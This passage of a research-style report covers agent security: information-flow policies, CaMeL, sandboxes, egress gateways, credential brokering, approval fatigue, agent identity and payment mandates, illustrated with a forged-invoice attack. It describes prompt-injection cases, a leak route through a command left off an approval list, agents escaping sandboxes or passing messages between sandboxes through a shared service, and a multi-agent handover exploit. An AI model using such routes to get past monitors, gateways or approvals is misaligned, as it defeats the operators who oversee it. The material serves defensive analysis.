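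One remedy is endorsement, which lets a policy treat a specific piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The firm could endorse an account number once it matches the supplier file. Similarly, FORGE's "provenance" policy checks whether the user asked for the action and where each detail of it came from, instead of rejecting everything the agent does after reading an outside email.

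Palumbo and colleagues compared this policy with the stricter FIDES rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent used GPT-4o. Every configuration repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added control | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
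|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with FIDES rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The strictest labels prevented the agent from doing more than half of its ordinary work and stopped hardly any more attacks than the provenance policy. Limiting the tools removed most of the danger while blocking much less of that work, though an attacker who needs only the payment tool could still use it.

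The figures for tasks under attack need some caution because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out, some of AgentDojo's planted instructions overwrite information the agent needs. In one case the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack has replaced the bill's details, so the agent could not complete the task whatever the defence.

### Writing the plan before reading the invoice

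CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source and applies the security policy before every tool call.

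The program for an invoice might open the document, use the quarantined model to extract the supplier, amount and account number, find the purchase order, and pay. White text on the invoice can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. But the forged note can make the quarantined model return the thief's account number, which the program then uses in the payment step. CaMeL therefore needs a rule about accounts on file, just as FORGE does.

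The fixed plan also makes the agent less flexible. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs but can't create a new one. If a liquidator writes to ask for payment into a different account and the program has no branch for that, the agent can't handle the request.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how CaMeL affects task completion by teams of agents, using five models. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so stronger models seem to cope better with the restrictions.

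In a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The test used fixed attacks, and adaptive attackers usually do better, so GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable. With so few successful attacks to prevent, this test can't show whether CaMeL's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for the strongest models. CaMeL also ran without any security policies, so the results measure only how well it protects the plan.

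Every attack that still worked exploited a handover between agents. In one demonstration, a database agent retrieved a list of job applicants, a coordinating agent summarised it, and a third agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the third agent. Although each agent was secure by itself, the third took the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the list to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered the share of tasks completed on the industrial benchmark by a further 3.2 points.

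CaMeL also has practical drawbacks. Developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model never receives the output. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences that filter text or adjust the prompt. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a simpler language built for security, because Python's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

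### Turning a policy into rules

Firms write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into rules that code can enforce. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. Wang and colleagues cite a recall of 70.96% for rules that a model generated for AgentSpec, so nearly three in ten necessary constraints were missing. A short payment policy should be easier to translate than the material in either test, but a firm would be unwise to use a model's translation without reading it. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that the rules cover every requirement and that each rule comes from a requirement.

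Listing the permissions an agent needs is easy if it only processes invoices, but much harder if it's a general-purpose assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps. An app's developers know what it's for and can list its permissions once, whereas an agent may get a different job with every request. Progent deals with this by having a model write each policy. The enforcement is then deterministic, but the policy is still a model's interpretation of what the user wanted. FORGE requires a fixed policy in advance, so it avoids that uncertainty but can't adapt to a job that nobody foresaw.

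A correct policy can still fail when programmers turn it into checks on low-level actions. To keep secrets from being sent out, Claude Code once required approval for a list of commands that could send data to unknown places. The list omitted a network-testing command, which an attacker could use to leak secrets.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses that case and ten other real attacks on agent products. The table groups all eleven by the security principle they violated.

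| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data never reaches an untrusted place | All eleven |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the access it needs | Microsoft Copilot data theft, Devin exposed ports, Devin secret leaks, Cursor AgentFlayer, Claude Code data theft, AI ClickFix |
| Complete mediation | Every action passes a check | Microsoft Copilot data theft, DeepSeek account takeover, Terminal DiLLMa |
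| Tamper resistance | Outsiders can't alter the trusted parts | ChatGPT long-term memory, Amp command execution |
| Allowance for human error | The design expects people to make mistakes | ChatGPT Operator prompt injection, AI ClickFix |

The researchers chose these cases, so the table can't show how common each failure is. But in all eleven, information flowed where it should not have. Labels can track such flows, though Wang and colleagues found this control in none of the 21 products.

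### The person who clicks "approve"

When no rule fits, the framework can ask a person for approval, and that person can read the note about the new bank and find it odd. But people who see too many requests stop reading them, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

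The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than an employee would. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Still, indifference alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, since the same kind of tester did better at the start.

The classifier is a model, so it can't provide the guarantee that a coded rule can. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. After Anthropic strengthened it, it still missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built to defeat it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

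Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only users know what they want. That is compatible with Anthropic's results if people make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for single actions. The invoice firm would probably do better to ask a clerk about each new bank account than about every payment over €10,000.

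### Should the framework hold the guarantee?

In the position paper *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (August 2026), Ng, Han and colleagues argue that the harness should enforce safety as a contract. The preventive part of the contract covers the permissions and gates described above. The other part covers evidence, and requires the harness to have proof beyond the model's own report before it accepts that a job is finished. If the invoice agent reported "paid", the harness would look for a bank confirmation that matches the purchase order. Of the 12 public agent systems the researchers examined, 11 recorded the output of tools, but only two required independent proof that a job was finished, and one of those was a benchmark.

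Ng and colleagues also reviewed 52 incidents from 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a working harness would have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. Because these judgements are hypothetical and assume that the harness works, they are better evidence that checks were missing than that checks would have worked.

NVIDIA takes the opposite view. Besides objecting that developers now build harnesses to be modified, it argues that safety logic in a harness contains assumptions about model behavior that go out of date as models improve, and that a control is ineffective if the agent can decline to use it. NVIDIA therefore wants the security boundary in place before the agent starts, with the harness and all its plugins running inside it.

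Some of this disagreement is about what "harness" means. Ng and colleagues use it for everything that connects a model to the world, including sandboxes, while NVIDIA uses it for the loop, context, tools and sessions. A sandbox that enforces a rule would satisfy both.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* emphasises the monitor's independence from the agent. The monitor can be spread over several places, including tool gateways, as long as together they check every action and the agent can't bypass them. The paper also responds to the worry that a capable enough model will escape any restriction. It argues that people can read and analyse explicit rules, and that tightening those rules never allows something they previously forbade, whereas retraining a model gives no such assurance.

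How far a firm can trust its framework therefore depends on what else the agent can do. If the invoice agent can only read invoices, look up suppliers and request payments, it has no obvious way to reach the code that checks those payments, and a rule in the framework may be nearly as strong as one outside it. If the agent can also run commands on the framework's machine, the payment rule has to run somewhere the agent can't change, and the firm has to close every other route to the bank.

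## How do sandboxes and network gateways limit an agent?

A sandbox can block the agent's other routes to the bank, and the firm can put the payment rule in a gateway outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it. NVIDIA (2026) credits much of the internet's safety to browsers that stopped trusting the code in web pages and put each page in its own sandbox, and it wants the same for agents.

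### Isolation

Engineers usually build sandboxes from containers or virtual machines. A container gives a group of programs its own view of files and the network, but it shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, though *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that have escaped from both.

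In NVIDIA's OpenShell, the agent runs in a sandbox next to a small program called a broker. When the agent tries to open a network connection, the broker catches the attempt and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor checks the request against the firm's policy, opens the real connection itself and relays the data. It therefore does the job of the gateway in the invoice example. (OpenShell's own "gateway" is the component through which people create agents and set their policies.)

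This works only if the agent has no other way out. When OpenShell runs on Docker, a common container system, it switches off the container's network and leaves only a private channel to the supervisor, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*. Docker's *Policies* similarly describes agent sandboxes that send their traffic through a web proxy, with exceptions only for destinations the firm adds. In *Flowsh* (2026), a research system, each sandbox's only outside connection is to a proxy.

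OpenShell has separate rules for files and processes. It makes system folders read-only, blocks folders that the policy doesn't list, and won't run the agent with administrator rights. The firm can change the network rules while the agent is running, but it has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one to change the file and process rules.

### Which addresses can the agent reach?

A default-deny policy blocks every outbound connection except those to destinations on an allowlist. Each entry in OpenShell's allowlist names a destination, a port and the programs that may connect. OpenShell also records a digital fingerprint of each program's file and refuses the connection if the file later changes. The firm could let only the payment tool connect to the bank, so a browser could not reach it even with a saved bank password.

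An entry can also restrict the kind of request. NVIDIA's *network policies* describes an entry for the company's hosted models that permits only requests to list the models or send a prompt. A similar entry for the bank might let the payment tool submit payments and check their status, but not add payees.

Some sandboxes can change the list of allowed sites partway through a job. In an example from Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), a sandbox can reach two software sites while it installs packages, then loses all web access.

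An allowlist limits where an agent can send data, but not what it sends. NVIDIA warns that an agent could leak files, credentials or its conversation history through any allowed destination. The firm can't block all of these destinations because the invoice agent needs to reach its email, the bank and, if the model runs elsewhere, the model provider.

### Keeping the bank password away from the agent

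Credential brokering lets an agent use a password or access key without holding it. OpenShell gives the agent a meaningless placeholder, and the supervisor replaces it with the real credential only in requests to approved destinations. In Cloudflare's version, code outside the sandbox adds the credential, so the agent doesn't even need a placeholder.

If hidden text on an invoice persuades the agent to post its bank password on a public website, the attacker gets nothing useful. But the attacker can still ask the agent to make a payment, and the supervisor will add the real password if the policy allows that payment. Brokering prevents someone from stealing the credential and using it elsewhere, but the payment rules have to prevent its misuse through the gateway. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that a service may also accidentally repeat the credential in its reply.

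Short-lived credentials reduce the harm from a leak, because a stolen key that expires after ten minutes is much less useful than a permanent password. NVIDIA recommends credentials that cover only the current task, expire soon and are easy to revoke. Cloudflare's system lets a firm replace a credential without restarting the agent, and the next request uses the new one.

### The forged invoice at the gateway

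Suppose the model fails to detect the forged note, and the framework has no rule about accounts. The payment tool then tries to send €48,200 to the thief.

1. The tool asks for a connection to the bank. The broker catches the attempt and passes it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination, the port and the program. All three are on the allowlist.
3. The supervisor decrypts the request and finds an instruction to create a payment, which the policy permits.
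4. The firm's own code reads the account number, doesn't find it on the list of approved accounts, and refuses the payment.

If the account had been on the list and the amount within the daily cap, the supervisor would have added the bank credential and forwarded the request.

Step 4 needs more work than the others. OpenShell's standard rules for this kind of web service match the destination, the type of request and the path (the part of the web address after the site's name), as do the rules in Microsoft Azure's *Control egress*. All three would be the same for a payment to the thief and a payment to the real supplier. The firm needs a gateway that can run the firm's own checks on the content. Cloudflare's can, because it passes the whole request to code the developer writes.

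### What can the gateway see?

Most internet traffic is encrypted between the program that sends it and the server that receives it. A gateway that forwards this traffic without decrypting it can record its destination, timing and approximate size, but can't read its contents, such as an account number.

To read the content, the gateway has to intercept the encrypted connection. The firm installs a certificate in the sandbox so that the agent's programs accept the gateway as if it were the bank. The gateway decrypts each request, checks it, and sends it over a second encrypted connection to the real bank. OpenShell and Cloudflare create a separate certificate authority for each sandbox. Cloudflare never shares the private key between sandboxes, so a key stolen from one would not expose the traffic of the others.

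| How the gateway treats the traffic | What it can read | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Passes it through encrypted | Destination, time and volume | Whether the agent can contact the bank |
| Decrypts it and applies standard rules | The whole request | Whether the agent can create payments |
| Decrypts it and runs the firm's own checks | The whole request | Which accounts the agent can pay, and how much |

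Decryption isn't always possible. Some services require the customer's software to prove its identity with its own certificate, and NVIDIA tells users to turn off decryption for those services. OpenShell then can't inspect requests or replace placeholders. If the bank requires such a certificate, the firm could run the payment tool as a separate service outside the sandbox, where the tool can hold the certificate and check the account number before contacting the bank.

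Neither the bank nor a gateway that reads every word can determine why the agent is paying. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised services from their system's guarantees. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make the related legal point that a firm's own runtime controls can determine which resources an agent reaches, but not the authority under which it acts. The gateway can confirm that the agent may use the bank, but not that anyone entitled to spend the money agreed to this purchase.

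Default settings also affect what gets blocked. OpenShell blocks unlisted destinations by default, but when a request to a listed destination breaks a more detailed rule, it logs the violation and forwards the request unless enforcement is switched on. A firm that writes a rule against adding payees but never switches on enforcement will only log the new payee. Azure offers three levels of inspection. Only the highest supports default deny, and at the lowest, traffic bypasses the policy altogether.

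### What never reaches the gateway

A network gateway handles only traffic that leaves the sandbox. If the invoice agent deletes unpaid invoices from its working folder or changes an account number in a local copy of the supplier file, no request reaches the gateway. The firm has to prevent these changes with file permissions or with rules in the framework.

File permissions can be just as incomplete. An agent with write access to a folder can usually write wrong data there as easily as correct data. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing a file but doesn't keep its contents secret, so an agent could read the payroll and send it to any address on the allowlist.

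### How these controls fail

A service on the allowlist may be able to do things that the agent can't. Suppose the firm blocks the agent's access to the bank but allows an online accounting service that has its own "pay" button. The agent can use the accounting service to pay the thief, and the instruction then goes from the accounting company's servers to the bank without passing through the firm's gateway. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in a similar way, through a shared package service.

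That service also broke the separation between sandboxes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that agents in different sandboxes could communicate by writing to it and reading from it. A firm can make the same mistake with a shared folder or database. A hijacked invoice agent might leave instructions there for the agent that orders supplies, and each sandbox would still appear to be working.

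Excess permissions make all these failures worse. NVIDIA lists long-lasting credentials and access beyond the current task among the common gaps in agent systems. If the firm's bank credential can also open new accounts or take out loans, a hole in the gateway's policy exposes those functions too.

A sandbox can fail without a flaw in its software if it is set up wrongly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a misconfigured sandbox let one of Meta's internal models reach the internet. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, machines that should have been isolated had live internet access, and the models compromised the production systems of three organisations.

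Testing the restrictions before the agent starts can catch such mistakes. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this before each run of their experiments. Their software attempted forbidden actions, tried several ways around the rules and checked that permitted actions still worked. If a restriction failed, the run didn't start.

The sandbox software can have flaws too. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that in August 2026 NVIDIA fixed two critical flaws in OpenShell, one of which let code escape the sandbox. A less severe flaw let requests bypass network rules. These flaws were in the layer that NVIDIA calls authoritative, and a firm that didn't install the update would still have them.

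### Moving the guard to separate hardware

If the supervisor runs on the same machine as the agent, an agent that takes over the operating system may be able to take over the supervisor too. NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform in September 2026 to address this problem. The platform combines OpenShell with Sentry, an optional monitor that runs on a separate chip, the BlueField-4 data processing unit. Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, reports the company's claim that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

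In October NVIDIA followed this with a design for whole data centres. One set of processors runs the models, another runs the agents and OpenShell, and BlueField-4 chips run Sentry (Pogorelec, 2026, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*). NVIDIA's September post includes a summary, labelled as AI-generated, that puts the BlueField-4 chip on the only path between the agent's machine and the model. If that is accurate, Sentry could stop an agent by cutting it off from its model, even after the agent had taken over its own machine.

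The performance figures for Sentry come from NVIDIA, and neither Mascellino nor Pogorelec cites an independent test. Accuracy matters more than speed, because a quarantine within milliseconds helps only if Sentry recognises the violation. A buyer would want to know how often it misses violations or stops harmless agents. Pogorelec reports that BBVA and Santander are exploring the design, but their interest doesn't show that it works.

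Airlock, from researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, runs the agent and OpenShell's supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor isolates from each other. An agent that controls its entire virtual machine still can't change the policy or read the credentials. The supervisor's virtual machine also contains a separate monitor that checks every file request, which closes part of the gap left by network gateways. This protection depends on the processor, its firmware and all the software in the supervisor's virtual machine having no serious flaws. Abdollahi and colleagues support their security claims by analysing the design. They built the prototype on a development board that imitates the necessary Arm security features, because no commercial processor had them yet.

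### What do the restrictions cost?

Davidovich and colleagues at the company Accomplish AI measured how much legitimate work agents can't do under restrictions. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, three times each, first with no restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy allowed access to 205 internet domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

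Every agent did worse and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its costs rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21%. Seven of the tasks were impossible because they required something the policy forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

Network limits probably caused only a small part of that fall. Removing administrator rights alone lowered the average to 66.9%, and all the other restrictions together lowered it by another 1.8 points. Only one task became impossible solely because an address was blocked, since agents could usually find the same software at an allowed one. But looking for an alternative takes time and money, and in runs where an agent hit any network block, it hit 10.5 on average.

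The agents in this experiment had no warning of the rules and saw only ordinary error messages. Restrictions might hinder an agent less if the firm tells it what is blocked and what to do instead. The experiment measured only how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how much security they provide.

Someone has to keep the allowlist up to date. This is easy for an invoice agent that needs four or five destinations, though payments will stop if the bank moves its payment service to a new address and nobody updates the list. It is much harder for a coding agent. The 205-domain list, adapted from one that Anthropic uses for Claude Code, left out 21 of the 30 domains that the tasks' standard solutions used. Adding the missing domains would block less work but give the agent 21 more places to send data.

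NVIDIA suggests using the log of refused requests to find missing addresses. OpenShell can also prompt a person to approve a new address while the agent is working. The approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so a careless one can leave the address open for weeks.

Delay seems to be a smaller problem. Abdollahi and colleagues ran an agent on 12 tasks, six times each, with plain OpenShell and with Airlock. The average time rose from 85.7 seconds with OpenShell to 91.4 with Airlock, about 7%. Work on the local machine slowed by a third, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Recording each new secure connection in an outside log before it opened raised the average to 95.0 seconds. The study had no runs without a sandbox, so it doesn't show how much delay OpenShell itself causes.

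A flaw in a shared component can also affect every agent that depends on it. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a kernel flaw weakened the isolation of one provider's live sandboxes. OpenShell reduces this risk by giving each sandbox its own supervisor, but sandboxes on one machine may still share a kernel. They also get their policies and credentials from the same central component, so an attacker who broke into it could get the credentials of every agent the firm runs.

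If the gateway blocks everything when it fails, no supplier gets paid, and if it lets everything through, the forged invoice may get paid. NVIDIA recommends choosing a safe state in advance, and adds that an abrupt stop isn't the safest choice for some systems. The invoice firm could queue payments during an outage and let a clerk make the urgent ones by hand.

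## What can outside intermediaries see and stop?

The firm's own gateway can't restrain an owner who wants to pay a shell company, and a thief who builds an agent to send forged invoices has no reason to install one. Someone else can only restrain them by controlling something the agent needs.

Five kinds of outsider are in that position. One is the website an agent visits, together with the site's delivery network. A company such as Cloudflare or Akamai runs this network, which receives requests on the site's behalf and filters out hostile ones.

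| Intermediary | What it sees | What it can refuse | How an operator could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted-model provider | Prompts and replies, including tool requests | A reply, or the whole account | Run an open-weight model |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, the computing it rents, where its traffic goes | New machines, or those already running | Buy hardware, or rent from a less careful host |
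| Identity issuer | Who applied for an ID, and in some designs each use of it | To issue or renew the ID | Borrow a person's login |
| Website and delivery network | Each request to that site | A page, a login or an order | Drive an ordinary browser, or use another site |
| Bank or payment network | Payer, payee, amount and time | A payment, or the account | Pay in cryptocurrency |

The model provider has by far the most context. It receives the invoice, the forged note and the model's request to pay, and it usually learns whether the payment went through. But it knows only what the deployer puts in the prompt. If the owner describes the shell company as a cleaning contractor, the provider has no bank records to check that against. An owner who wants to avoid attention can also split the work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole scheme.

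A cloud host's refusal to run an agent has limited effect, because the agent's framework is ordinary software that can run on a laptop if a model provider elsewhere does the heavy computing. The host has more leverage over somebody who wants to run a large open-weight model, since that takes expensive chips that most people have to rent. Hosts also tend to know little about what their customers' programs do, and some offer machines that encrypt their memory so that the host can't read it.

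Banks and card networks can refuse a payment whichever model the agent uses. They are little help against an agent that writes malware or harasses somebody, because it may never buy anything. Some agents can also pay without going through a bank or card network. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) audits Agentverse, a platform where anyone can register an agent without asking permission. Its agents can pay each other in ordinary money through Stripe, in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency or in the platform's own token. A thief would accept the token, even though a legitimate business such as a packaging supplier probably wouldn't. Agentverse had more than 36,000 registered agents by March 2026, though many of them may do very little.

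### Tying an agent to a responsible person

An intermediary that can't tell whose agent it is dealing with must either let everyone in or keep everyone out. Many agents log in with a person's password. NIST warns that shared passwords make agents hard to tell from people, and recommends giving each agent its own credentials, bound to whoever operates it.

Chan and colleagues separate three things that are often called "agent identity". *Identity binding* confirms who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions. *Certification* backs up a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can reach or how much autonomy its owner has allowed. An *agent ID* holds this information for one running copy of an agent. Each copy needs its own ID because two firms may run the same model in the same framework for different purposes, and a bank that bans one firm's agent may have no reason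 to ban the other's.

Delegation adds a scope, a statement of what the responsible person allows the agent to do.

1. An issuer checks who the finance manager is and that the manager may act for the firm.
2. The firm's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public one to the issuer.
3. The manager approves a scope, such as "pay suppliers on file, up to €10,000 a day, until 31 December".
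4. The issuer puts the firm's identity, the public key, the scope and an expiry date into a credential and signs it.
5. With each payment request, the firm's software sends the credential and signs the request with the private key.

The bank can then verify both signatures without calling anyone. The issuer's signature shows that nobody has altered the credential, and the firm's signature shows that the sender holds the matching private key. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, recommends three checks on every consequential request. The service should first establish who sent it, then whether the person's permission covers this exact action and is still valid, and finally whether the action is within the service's own limits. If the request passes all three checks, the service acts and sends the person a receipt.

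OAuth, a widely used standard, already lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. But the account may be held under a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues also point out that no comparable system exists for agents dealing with each other, or for an insurer or supervisor who shares responsibility for an agent.

Revocation makes an ID useful after something goes wrong. The bank can check the credential with the issuer before every payment, so revocation takes effect immediately, but the issuer then learns each time the agent uses its bank. Or the issuer can make credentials that expire quickly and stop renewing them. A bank that looks only at the expiry date will keep accepting a revoked credential until it expires. If an agent makes *r* requests a minute and its credential lasts *L* minutes, up to *r* × *L* requests can still get through. At two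 payments a minute, that is 2,880 payments with a one-day credential and 20 with a ten-minute one. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends short-lived IDs, a fresh check at each critical operation, and revocation for compromised or altered agents.

Delegation is harder to manage when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks a currency agent to convert the money, and that agent asks a third to make the transfer. The bank sees only the third. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* warns that responsibility and scope can fragment along such a chain, and advises firms to write an explicit policy for it. A sensible rule would let each agent pass on no more authority than it received, and would keep the manager's name attached throughout. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores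 identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes logs that serve the same purpose by tracing an action back to the agent and then to the human who delegated the authority.

Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre was still asking industry what information an agent's identity needs to include, in NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) found several converging efforts but no ratified standard by the middle of the year. In October, NIST published principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

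NIST's project is also limited to agents inside an organisation. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* points out that it does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. Banks and shops deal mostly with outside agents, so the firm could follow NIST's guidance perfectly and still find that its bank can't read the agent's ID.

### Signed web requests

Websites have long tried to recognise automated visitors by the name a program gives itself in each request, or by the internet address the request comes from. But any program can copy a name, and customers of one cloud host may share an address. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that Cloudflare engineers helped write and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) took up in 2025, replaces both with a signature.

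The agent's operator publishes a public key at a fixed place on its website. Each request from the agent's software then carries the address of that key, an expiry time, and a signature made with the matching private key. The site receiving the request, or its content delivery network, fetches the public key and verifies the signature. The signature covers the destination's name, so a dishonest site can't reuse it to pose as the agent elsewhere.

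The signature proves which operator sent the request, but not that the operator is honest. It also doesn't identify the customer the agent is working for or show what that customer allowed. In its basic form, it doesn't cover the contents of an order either. A shop therefore still needs a delegated credential or a login before it lets the agent spend anyone's money.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was among the first to sign its requests, in 2025, and in October of that year Visa announced a protocol for shopping agents that uses the same signatures. Signatures cannot identify an agent whose operator chooses not to sign, and adoption is partial. Loosemore reported in August 2026 that some agents running in the cloud sign their traffic, while others work inside the customer's own browser or phone and may look exactly like the customer.

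### Payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, has two main kinds. If the person is present, the agent fills a cart and the person signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and the price. If the person wants the agent to buy something later, they sign an "intent mandate" in advance that sets conditions, such as a price limit and a deadline. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent is involved and whether a human was present.

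The protocol is for shopping, but the idea would also suit the invoice agent. The finance manager could sign a mandate to pay the packaging supplier, at the account ending 20, up to €10,000 this month. If the forged note led the agent to request €48,200 for the account ending 77, the bank would compare the request with the mandate and refuse it. The agent couldn't sign a new mandate because the signing key would be on the manager's phone.

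A mandate doesn't stop a fraudulent payment if the thief has fooled the manager who signs it, or if the signer is the owner with the shell company. The signature still gives the bank evidence of who approved the payment, which makes it harder to blame the agent afterwards.

A list of partners shows interest in mandates, but not how many people use them. In August 2026, Loosemore judged that payment networks were investing heavily, but that agents were paying for things on their own only "at the margins".

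### Amazon against Perplexity

Websites can also refuse agents that have done nothing wrong. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon wanted the agent off its site and accused Perplexity in its complaint of making the agent look like an ordinary Chrome browser. The public dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's platform (PYMNTS, 2026, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*).

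On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. They also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

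Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon can still try to detect Perplexity's AI shopping agent and block it with software. A court lifted a temporary ban on the agent, but that does not oblige Amazon to serve it. The court was deciding whether the ban should stand while the case continues, and Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) notes that the trial is still to come. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling by concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

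The ruling does make websites a weaker place to stop agents, though, because a site's software can block only the agents it recognises. If an agent can pass as its user without legal penalty, an operator who expects it to be blocked has good reason not to sign its requests. Web Bot Auth makes this worse in one respect, since a shop can use the same signature to admit an agent or to block it. Operators will probably identify their agents only where doing so gets them better treatment than an anonymous browser would get.

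### Customer checks for cloud computing

Banks have to find out who their customers are, a practice called know your customer (KYC). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to extend it to companies that rent out computing power. Egan and Heim want the US government to require such checks for advanced AI development. Heim and colleagues go further, proposing that cloud companies secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers claim, and enforce the rules.

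This kind of check could start with company documents and a search of sanctions lists. The host could then record how much computing the customer uses and investigate any use that doesn't fit the customer's stated business. This is fairly practical for training large models, because the customers are few and easy to identify and each job runs for a long time. Ansari argues that the same companies could check people who *run* models, but that nobody has worked out how. Running a model means answering huge numbers of small requests, many from other programs.

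Resellers make customer checks harder. The crooked owner may rent the invoice agent from a software company, which buys access to a model from a provider, which rents its chips from a cloud host. The host has checked the provider, and the provider may have checked the software company, but neither knows about the owner. Customer checks can identify the owner only if each company in the chain checks its own customers and keeps records that the others can use in an investigation.

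Regulators have focused on training because they treated it as the main source of a model's abilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but sets no such threshold for running it. In a hypothetical case from Ansari, an ability takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model must answer in one attempt, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason for longer or combine many attempts. The developer could then train the model with a tenth of the operations in the EU threshold and make up the difference with more computing when the model is in use.

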